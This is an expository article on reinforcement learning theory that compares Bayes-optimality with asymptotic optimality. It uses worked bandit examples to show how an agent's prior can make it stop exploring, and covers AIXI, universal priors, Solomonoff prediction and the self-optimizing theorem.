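# Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality: how the choice of prior shapes what a learning agent does

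## What a learning agent can be optimal at

Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality are two standards for judging an agent that must act in an environment it does not know. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest possible average reward over the environments it might be facing, weighted by a prior. An agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, whichever of them it is in, its behaviour in the long run becomes as good as any behaviour could be from that point on.

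Both standards belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. In some classes of environments a single agent meets both, but this is not guaranteed. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) notes that a Bayesian agent can fall short of optimal behaviour even when the class is finite, all its environments are deterministic and every prior weight is positive.

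### Agents, environments and value

An agent and its environment interact in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history $h_{<t}$ is the list of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

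A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action, or a distribution over actions, for every possible history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action. Together the two rules determine how likely any history is:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Much of reinforcement learning restricts the environments it considers. In a multi-armed bandit, which models a row of slot machines with fixed payout rates, the next reward depends only on the latest action. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. General reinforcement learning drops both restrictions. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that gives no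 observations and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". No finite set of states captures this environment, though a short program does. General environments also never restart, and they may contain traps, which are regions of low reward that the agent cannot leave.

The agent does not know the true environment, usually written $\mu$. The theory assumes only that $\mu$ belongs to some countable class $\mathcal{M}$, often the class of all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) motivates the choice of computable environments with the strong Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that the universe is computable, possibly with the help of random noise.

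An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the theory gives each step $k$ a discount weight $\gamma_k$ and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\,r_k \mid h_{<t}\,\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \cdots$$

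Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the remaining discount weight, keeps the value on the same scale from 0 to 1 at every step. Without this division, every policy's value would shrink to zero over time, and all statements about the limit would become trivial.

How far ahead the agent plans depends on the discount weights. The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$, so that everything later can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ with $\gamma < 1$, the horizon stays the same. The next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight when $\gamma = 0.9$, and the next 459 do when $\gamma = 0.99$. Other discount functions make the horizon grow. For example, the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ give $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, so an agent at step $t$ has to look $9t$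 steps ahead to cover 90 per cent of the remaining weight. Lattimore and Hutter compare this growing horizon with that of people, who generally become less short-sighted as they grow older. The horizon affects which guarantees are possible, because it determines how long an agent must explore before it can rule out a payoff that arrives late.

### Why the best policy for the true environment is no usable standard

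The optimal value in an environment $\nu$ from a history $h_{<t}$ is $V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) = \sup_\pi V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$. Some policy attains this value if the sets of actions and percepts are finite, rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) assumes these conditions throughout. A designer who knew $\mu$ would only have a planning problem, which is to compute the best policy for $\mu$ and run it, but a learning agent has to start without knowing $\mu$.

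This does not yet rule out a single policy that does well in every environment, because a policy depends on the entire history and can act differently after evidence for different environments. One might hope for a policy that matches the informed one everywhere, apart from a modest loss of reward while it learns.

Marcus Hutter refuted that hope with a pair of environments, first in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and later, at more length, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Both environments have two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent's first action determines all later rewards. In $\mu_1$, choosing 1 leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and choosing 0 leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. Environment $\mu_0$ is the same with the two actions swapped.

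An informed policy, chosen with knowledge of the environment, has value 1 in either environment. An uninformed policy that chooses action 1 with probability $q$ has value $q$ in $\mu_1$ and $1-q$ in $\mu_0$. These values add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed one half. An agent that chooses deterministically loses the full reward at every step in one of the two environments, so its regret there (the reward lost compared with the informed policy) is $m$ after $m$ steps. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent receives no evidence before the choice that determines all its rewards.

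Even without traps, the gap to the informed policy can be large. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also has an example in which one of $N$ actions always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. An agent that tries the actions in a fixed order will, in one of the $N$ environments, fail $N-1$ times before it finds the right one. With $N = 1000$ and geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that tries the actions one after another and then stays with the right one has an average value of about 0.1 over the thousand environments, while the informed policy has value 1 in each.

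A workable standard therefore has to be weaker. Bayes-optimality concerns average performance across environments, so a Bayes-optimal agent can still fail in some of them. Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to eventually perform optimally in every environment, however badly it does early on.

### Bayes-optimality

A prior $w$ assigns a positive weight $w(\nu)$ to each environment in $\mathcal{M}$, and the weights sum to 1. Averaging the environments with these weights produces a single new environment, the mixture $\xi$:

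$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

or $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$ for short. Here $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the probability of the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ in environment $\nu$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. As data come in, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the data well:

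$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

In a two-armed bandit from the paper by Cohen and colleagues, arm 1 pays 1 with probability 2/3 and arm 0 pays 1 with probability 1/3. Suppose the class contains this bandit and its mirror image, with the probabilities swapped, and each has prior weight 1/2. Before any data, the mixture gives arm 1 a success probability of 1/2. If the agent pulls arm 1 and wins, the posterior weight of the first bandit rises to 2/3, and the mixture's success probability for arm 1 rises to 5/9. Each further win on arm 1 doubles the odds in favour of the first bandit, and each loss halves them.

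After any history $h$, the value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the posterior:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_{\nu} V_\nu^\pi(h)\;w(\nu \mid h).$$

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximizes this quantity after every history. More than one policy may qualify, because two actions can tie. The definition is consistent over time, meaning that if a Bayes-optimal agent reaches some history and plans again from its posterior, its original plan for that history is still optimal.

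In the heaven-and-hell pair, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the action that leads to heaven in the environment with more prior weight. If $\mu_1$ has weight 0.6, the agent chooses action 1 and has an average value of 0.6, which no policy can beat.

Bayes-optimality does not mean taking whatever looks best at the moment. The value in the mixture includes rewards that the agent will earn only because of what it learns on the way. Suppose that one arm always pays 0.5, while another pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with a 40 per cent chance that it is the good kind. The unknown arm has an expected immediate reward of only 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, though, trying it once and then keeping the better arm has the value

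$$0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times (0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 0.67,$$

against 0.5 for never trying it. The Bayes-optimal agent tries it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, contrast this built-in exploration with methods that add a bonus for novelty. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only where it expects the knowledge to pay, and how much it expects depends on the prior.

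### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak forms of asymptotic optimality for deterministic environments. Later papers use the same definitions for environments with chance, where the limit has to hold with probability 1. A policy $\pi$ has strong asymptotic optimality in the class $\mathcal{M}$ if, for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

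with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ itself produces in $\mu$. It has weak asymptotic optimality if the same gap goes to zero on average over time, again for every $\mu$ and with probability 1:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<k}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<k})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Cohen and colleagues use their two-armed bandit to illustrate the difference between strong and weak asymptotic optimality. The best policy always pulls arm 1 and has value 2/3. Each pull of arm 0 lowers the expected reward by 1/3, so at any time the agent's value falls short of the best policy's by one third of the discounted share of future pulls that go to arm 0. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the probability of pulling arm 1 to approach 1, while for weak asymptotic optimality it is enough that the fraction of pulls that go to arm 1 approaches 1.

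Suppose an agent has found the better arm but goes back to the other one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It does this only 20 times in the first million steps, and the average gap goes to zero. But at each of those steps the gap under geometric discounting is at least $(1-\gamma)/3$, and there are infinitely many of them. The agent is therefore weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter write that a weakly asymptotically optimal policy "can still make infinitely many bad mistakes", as long as the fraction of time it spends on them goes to zero. They regard this allowance as necessary if an agent is to learn the true environment. They also proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments when the discount function is computable.

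These definitions require a policy to meet the condition for every $\mu$ in the class. A policy that always pulls arm 1, regardless of the results, is optimal in the bandit above. With the arms swapped, the same policy has a gap of 1/3 at every step, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in any class that contains both bandits. A policy must respond to evidence to meet the condition in both.

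Leike also considers asymptotic optimality in mean, which is implied by the strong form and requires the expected gap to go to zero. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, which only requires the gap to end up no larger than a chosen $\varepsilon$. This version suits agents that never stop experimenting. If an agent in the bandit has identified the better arm but still picks an arm at random in 10 per cent of steps, it pulls arm 0 in 5 per cent of all steps, and the gap settles at 1/60. The agent fails both of the original definitions but meets the relaxed one for any $\varepsilon$ of 1/60 or more.

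### The two standards side by side

| | Bayes-optimality | Strong asymptotic optimality | Weak asymptotic optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Average over the class, weighted by the prior | Each environment separately | Each environment separately |
| Time | Every step from the first, with discounting | The limit only | The long-run average only |
| Comparison | The best value attainable in the mixture | The best value attainable in the true environment from the current history | The same, averaged over time |
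| Heaven-and-hell pair | Choose heaven in the likelier environment | Either first action passes | Either first action passes |

An average lets good results in one environment make up for bad results in another. Since values lie between 0 and 1, an environment with a prior weight of 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 to any policy's initial value. A Bayes-optimal agent may do as badly as possible there if this gains it slightly more elsewhere. Asymptotic optimality does not allow this trade, because an environment with a tiny weight counts as much as any other.

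Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality also treat time very differently. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight in a policy's initial value. Asymptotic optimality puts no weight on those steps, or on the first million. In the problem where only one of a thousand actions is rewarded, an agent could repeat a wrong action for a million steps, then search, and still have a gap of exactly zero once it found the rewarded action. Leike describes criteria of this kind as tail events, which no finite stretch of behaviour can affect, and notes that their exclusive concern with the distant future is in tension with a discount function that favours the present.

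In the heaven-and-hell pair, an agent that has made the wrong choice has value 0, and the best value it can still attain is also 0. The gap is zero, so the trapped agent counts as optimal under the criterion in the third row of the table. Hutter thought this criterion fairer than comparing the agent with a policy that was informed from the start, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly and had made only one wrong decision. The criterion may not satisfy someone who cares what actually happens to the agent.

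Leike nevertheless concludes that, of the notions of optimality proposed for general reinforcement learning, only asymptotic optimality is both objective and non-trivial. It is objective because its definition contains no prior, whereas changing the prior can change which policies are Bayes-optimal. This objectivity is limited, since someone still has to choose the class $\mathcal{M}$ and the discount function, and a policy that is asymptotically optimal for one choice may not be for another.

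### Universal priors and AIXI

Bayes-optimality needs a prior, and in a general setting there may be little knowledge on which to base one. One proposal is to include every environment that a computer could simulate and to give more weight to simpler ones. A universal prior does this. In the standard version,

$$w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Ten extra bits of program length reduce the weight by a factor of 1024. The class usually contains all lower semicomputable environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, because the mixture $\xi$ then belongs to the class as well.

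AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent under this prior. At each step it weighs all the environments by their posterior probabilities and takes the action with the highest value in the resulting mixture. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but it does not obtain the highest reward in every environment. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical reference point for practical agents.

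In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter discusses whether one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction, just as many people regard the Bayesian solution to a bandit problem as optimal once they accept a uniform prior over the payout rates. Hutter also conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not.

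A universal prior does not remove the difficulty in the heaven-and-hell pair either. The programs for $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are almost the same, and which of them is shorter can depend on the choice of universal machine. If one program is one bit shorter, its environment gets twice the weight. If the rest of the mixture is neutral between the two first actions, that one-bit difference determines AIXI's first action, and therefore every reward it will ever receive in either environment.

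## Why evidence corrects a prior in prediction but not always in action

In the heaven-and-hell pair, one bit of program length can determine all the reward AIXI ever receives. The same bit matters very little to a pure predictor with the same universal prior. Such a predictor forecasts each symbol in a sequence from the earlier ones, and its forecasts don't affect what comes next.

### How many errors a poor prior can cost

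Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. His distribution $M$ gives each string $x$ the probability that a universal Turing machine's output begins with $x$ when its program is a sequence of fair coin flips. At each step, the method predicts the symbol that is most probable under $M$, given the symbols so far.

Suppose the sequence is deterministic and computable, and the shortest program that prints it has $K$ bits. The coin flips produce that program with probability $2^{-K}$, so $M$ gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. When the predictor names a wrong symbol, $M$ gave that symbol at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one had at most 1/2. Every error therefore at least halves the probability that $M$ has given to the sequence so far. This probability starts at 1 and cannot fall below $2^{-K}$, so the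 predictor makes at most $K$ errors in the whole infinite sequence.

The invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can depend on the reference machine. For any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every sequence $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_{U'}(x) + c.$$

The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter that makes $U$ imitate $U'$, and it is the same for all sequences. So changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant, and each extra bit allows at most one more error.

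The constant can be large. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a universal machine that has no programs of length $m$ or less, for any chosen $m$. With that machine, the guaranteed bound on errors is at least $m$, even for a sequence of zeros, though the number of errors is still finite. Leike adds that the probability $M$ gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. Some short programs match the sequence up to an easily described step, such as step $10^{100}$, and then depart from it, so $M$ must give them some probability until then.

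### Domination

The error bound rests on the fact that $M$ never gives the true sequence less than a fixed fraction of its true probability. Any mixture $\xi$ that gives the true distribution $\mu$ a positive prior weight $w(\mu)$ has the same property, which is called domination:

$$\xi(x_{1:t}) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x_{1:t}) \quad \text{for every string } x_{1:t}.$$

The inequality holds because $w(\mu)\,\mu(x_{1:t})$ is one of the terms in the sum $\xi(x_{1:t})$, and the other terms cannot be negative. If $w(\mu)$ is one in a thousand, the mixture gives every sequence at least a thousandth of its true probability, no matter how long the sequence is.

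A forecaster that kept making the same mistake could not satisfy this inequality. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, and a forecaster always predicts heads with probability 1/2. The ratio of the probability it gives the observed flips to their true probability typically shrinks by about 5.5 per cent per flip, and falls below one in a thousand after some 120 flips. A mixture that gives the true coin a prior weight of one in a thousand can never let this ratio fall below that weight, so its forecasts have to improve.

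Solomonoff proved a general bound of this kind for binary sequences, and Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives it for any finite set of symbols:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x_t}\big(\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The left side adds up the squared forecasting errors over all time. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, the total is at most 13.8. The forecast for some symbol is then off by more than 0.1 at fewer than 1,400 steps in expectation, however long the sequence runs. With a prior weight of one in a trillion, the bound only doubles. If the class doesn't contain the truth exactly but contains a distribution whose total relative entropy from the truth (a measure of how different two distributions are) stays below $c$, the bound grows only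 by $c$.

Even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes errors on a random sequence. With the coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, such a predictor is wrong on a third of the flips. A result in Leike's thesis implies that a mixture with a prior weight of one in a million on this coin makes, in expectation, at most about 83 more errors than the informed predictor. When the true probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2, the excess can keep growing, but no faster than about the square root of the informed predictor's own number of errors.

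### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that evidence can bring whole probability distributions together, including what they imply about the distant future. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the forecaster's beliefs. The theorem requires $P$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, which means that every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. In that case, with $P$-probability 1,

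$$\sup_A \big|\,Q(A \mid x_{<t}) - P(A \mid x_{<t})\,\big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The supremum covers all events $A$, including those that no finite amount of data can settle. Leike's example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If this hypothesis is true and the forecaster's mixture dominates the true distribution, the forecaster's probability for it goes to 1, even though the forecaster has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

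Domination guarantees absolute continuity. If $\xi(A) = 0$, then $w(\mu)\,\mu(A) = 0$, and since $w(\mu) > 0$, $\mu(A) = 0$. A mixture therefore merges with the truth whatever positive prior weight it gave the truth. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents the theorem in terms of two agents with different priors who observe the same data. If both give positive weight to the truth, both merge with it and therefore with each other. Statisticians have often cited such results in response to critics who complain that priors are subjective.

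The weight does have to be positive. A hypothesis with a prior weight of zero keeps a posterior weight of zero, whatever the data.

Merging also concerns forecasts, which can become accurate without the forecaster identifying the true distribution. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that happens, Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights. This is harmless in pure prediction, because the two hypotheses forecast the observed data equally well. It can be harmful when an agent chooses actions, because the hypotheses may disagree about the results of actions the agent does not take.

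### What an acting agent learns

Once the policy $\pi$ is fixed, an agent's history is a random sequence with distribution $\mu^\pi$ in the true environment and $\xi^\pi$ in the mixture. Domination still holds in the form $\xi^\pi \ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi$, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies.

A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1. The policy's values under $\xi$ and $\mu$ therefore differ by no more than the largest disagreement between $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ about any future event, and merging shrinks this disagreement to zero. It follows that for every environment $\mu$ in the class and every policy $\pi$,

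$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. This is on-policy convergence: the agent comes to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will earn. The result allows a growing effective horizon, because the opinions merge about the entire future.

The same policy $\pi$ appears in both values and also generates the history. The result gives no guarantee for off-policy learning, which is learning the value of one policy while following another. For another policy $\pi'$, domination still holds between $\xi^{\pi'}$ and $\mu^{\pi'}$, but it makes the forecasts accurate only on the histories that $\pi'$ produces. An agent that follows $\pi$ may never see such a history, so it can estimate the value of $\pi$ exactly while the best attainable value $V_\mu^*$ is much higher.

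### Two agents that agree on all the data

The earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and an unknown arm shows how this can happen. Call the sure action A and the unknown one B, where B pays either always 1 or always 0. An agent that gave B a 40 per cent chance of always paying 1 tried it. Now suppose that one agent puts that chance at 5 per cent and another at 1 per cent, again with $\gamma = 0.9$.

If $p$ is the probability that B is good, the same calculation as before gives a value of $0.45 + 0.55\,p$ for trying B once and then keeping the better action. Always choosing A has a value of 0.5, so trying B is better only if $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Both agents have a $p$ below that threshold, so the Bayes-optimal policy for each is to choose A.

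Each step then gives a reward of 0.5. Under both hypotheses about B, this outcome had probability 1, so observing it leaves each agent's posterior equal to its prior. After a million steps, one agent still thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is good, and the other still thinks the chance is 1 per cent. They have seen the same data, given the truth positive weight and made no prediction errors, but they will disagree about B forever. If B is good, each loses 0.5 in reward at every step. Both would learn whether B is good from seeing a single pull of it, even by someone else.

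Suppose the prior probabilities of the two versions of B come from program lengths. If the program for the good version is three bits longer than the program for the bad one, the odds that B is good are 1 to 8, a probability of 1/9, and the agent tries B. If it is four bits longer, the probability is 1/17, and the agent never tries B. In Solomonoff prediction, the extra bit would add at most one error to the bound. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* concludes that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, and supports this with priors designed to keep the agent from gathering the data that would correct them.

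### The self-optimizing theorem

In some classes of environments, a Bayes-optimal agent does learn enough to act optimally. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls a policy self-optimizing if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. Its main theorem is that if a class has any self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimizing.

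The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi^*$ with a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, where $\pi_t$ takes over at step $t$. Suppose that the gap between $\pi_t$ and the optimum goes to zero in every environment $\nu$ of the class. Then, at any history $h_{<t}$,

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\big(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_t}\big).$$

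The first inequality holds because the sum includes the term on the left and no term is negative. The second holds because no policy has a higher posterior-average value than $\pi_\xi^*$. By assumption, the right side goes to zero. In the true environment, the posterior weight $w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the agent's gap goes to zero too. For example, if $\pi_t$ is within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and the true environment has a posterior weight of 0.1, the Bayes-optimal agent is within 0.01 of the optimum there.

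Leike calls the theorem a source of "great confusion" because its result depends on which agent generated the history $h_{<t}$. The policies $\pi_t$ have to do well when they take over from the Bayes-optimal agent, on the history that agent has produced. If some exploring policy eventually does well only on its own history, the theorem shows only that the Bayes-optimal policy would act almost optimally if it inherited that history. The agents in the example above will not pull B themselves, although they could make good use of the result if another agent pulled it.

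### Why ergodic processes with a growing horizon qualify

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the latest observation is called the state, and Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The agent can then reach every state from any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

For these processes, a suitable $\pi_t$ ignores the history, takes random actions for a while, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then acts optimally for those estimates. After $\Delta$ random steps, the error in the estimates is on the order of $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$. Because $\pi_t$ can start from any state and uses no earlier data, it works even if the Bayes-optimal agent has explored very little before.

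The random phase must also lose the agent almost no value, which requires the effective horizon to grow. Hutter's condition is that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t \to 1$, which the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ satisfy. With these weights, a test phase of 1,000 steps that begins at step 1,000,000 takes up only 0.1 per cent of the remaining discount weight. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, the same phase takes up more than 99.99 per cent, whenever it begins.

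The problem with actions A and B is a bandit, a special case of an ergodic process, and a growing horizon resolves the disagreement. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the best time to try B is around step $2/p - 4$, where $p$ is the probability the agent started with. The agent that started at 5 per cent tries B around step 36, and the one that started at 1 per cent tries it around step 196. They agree once both have tried it, so the prior determines only how long each agent waits.

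Hutter also proved a version without discounting, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. An explorer can take random actions for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount on the order of $m^{-1/3}$. If $m$ is a million, it explores for about 10,000 steps and the shortfall is about 0.01, up to a constant that depends on the process. If the class is finite, the Bayes-optimal agent achieves the same rate.

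A growing horizon is hard to implement in practice. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, discuss Joel Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI, which searches ahead only to the end of the current episode, such as one game. A discount factor of 0.99999 would require searching about 100,000 steps ahead, which Sunehag and Hutter consider completely infeasible for this kind of search. An agent that plans only to the end of an episode tends to keep a poor policy because it explores too little, so Veness and colleagues added random exploratory moves.

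### Why the theorem does not cover all computable environments

If the theorem's assumption held for the class of all computable environments, a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy would be strongly asymptotically optimal in that class. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this is impossible for computable discount functions, so the assumption must fail for the class of all computable environments.

Evidence can fail to correct a prior in action because computable environments can make an agent give up substantial reward to explore, at every stage. Suppose that staying put gives a reward of 0.25 per step, and that a corridor entered at step $t$ gives no reward for $t$ steps. In one environment the corridor leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and in another it leads back to the start. With discount weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the corridor takes up half of the remaining weight whenever the agent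 enters it. Entering is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.125 in the second, while staying out is worth 0.25.

If the agent has never entered the corridor, a policy $\pi_t$ that enters loses 0.125 in the environment without the reward, and one that stays out loses 0.25 in the environment with it. Randomizing between the two cannot bring both losses to zero. Waiting does not help either, because the corridor grows as fast as the horizon. Even an agent that has been through the corridor and found nothing can never rule out a reward there, because in some computable environments the reward appears only after some later step. Orseau's proof that Bayes-optimal agents are not asymptotically optimal in this class uses a similar corridor.

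## Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent tries an unfamiliar action only while the discounted reward it expects to gain from the information exceeds the reward it expects to give up. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. How certain an agent must be depends on how much reward it expects to lose by exploring, so it may stop while it still has serious doubts.

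### What one pull is worth

In the earlier example, arm A always pays 0.5, and the untried arm B pays either always 1 or always 0. Let $w$ be the prior probability that B is good. The earlier threshold of 1/11 is a special case of a general rule, which follows from comparing the possible loss from one pull of B with the possible gain.

Pulling B changes the expected reward of the current step from 0.5 to $w$. Under geometric discounting, one step carries a share $1-\gamma$ of the remaining discount weight, so the pull costs $(1-\gamma)(0.5-w)$. With probability $w$, the agent discovers that B is good and earns an extra 0.5 at every later step. The later steps carry the share $\gamma$, so the information is worth $0.5\,\gamma w$. The agent pulls B if

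$$0.5\,\gamma w > (1-\gamma)(0.5-w), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > \frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}.$$

The threshold is about 0.33 for $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.091 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.0099 for $\gamma = 0.99$. More patient agents will explore at lower prior probabilities, but for every $\gamma$ below 1, some positive prior probabilities are too small to justify even one pull.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that assigns prior probability 0.08 to B being good stays with A, because the expected loss from trying B is 0.042 and the expected gain is only 0.036. An agent with a prior probability of 0.10 pulls B at once, because its expected loss is 0.040 and its expected gain is 0.045. A's rewards never change the first agent's belief about B, so it never tries B. If B is good, the first agent loses 0.5 per step forever, while the second loses nothing. If B is bad, the second agent loses 0.5 once.

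Each agent chose correctly given its own prior. For the agent at 0.08, trying B would have lowered its expected value from 0.5 to 0.494. The difference is small because the agent is close to the threshold, where both choices have the same expected value. But if B is in fact good, the decision matters far more, because the agent's value is 0.5 if it doesn't try B and 1 if it does.

### Giving up on a good arm after bad luck

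An agent that does explore may also stop too soon. Suppose B now pays 1 with a probability of either 2/3 or 1/3, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. A still pays 0.5. As in the earlier bandit with these success rates, each win doubles the odds that B is good and each loss halves them, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses.

The agent has to decide how large a deficit it will tolerate. Consider a plan to leave B once losses exceed wins by $j$. If B is good, let $\tau$ be the number of pulls until losses have gained one on wins, and let $x$ be the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\gamma^\tau$ counts as 0 if this never happens. A loss on the next pull, with probability 1/3, ends the wait. A win, with probability 2/3, means the agent must go through two such waits, so

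$$x = \gamma\left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 x^2\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $x$ is about 0.392. The corresponding number for a bad arm is twice as large, 0.785. While the agent stays with B, it earns 1/6 more per step than with A if B is good and 1/6 less if B is bad. Weighting the two cases equally, the plan improves on always choosing A by

$$\tfrac{1}{12}\left[(1 - x^j) - (1 - (2x)^j)\right] = \tfrac{1}{12}\left[(2x)^j - x^j\right].$$

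This comes to 0.033 for $j = 1$, 0.038 for $j = 2$ and 0.035 for $j = 3$, and it declines after that. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore leaves B when losses outnumber wins by two, even though it still thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is good. Playing A gives it no information about B, so it never returns to B.

Setting $\gamma = 1$ in the equation for $x$ gives the probability that losses on a good arm ever gain one on wins, which is 1/2. They gain two with probability 1/4. So in a quarter of the cases where B is better, the Bayes-optimal agent abandons it for ever. Two losses in a row at the beginning are enough. A more patient agent tolerates a larger deficit and makes this error less often:

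| Discount factor | Leaves B when losses lead by | Probability it then gives to B being good | Chance of abandoning a good B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The errors that persist are underestimates. An agent that overestimates a bad arm keeps pulling it until the losses correct the belief, which happens with probability 1, but an agent that underestimates a good arm stops collecting the data that would correct its belief. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) describes this asymmetry as the "hot stove effect", a term from Jerker Denrell and James March. The effect can occur even when the learner is rational.

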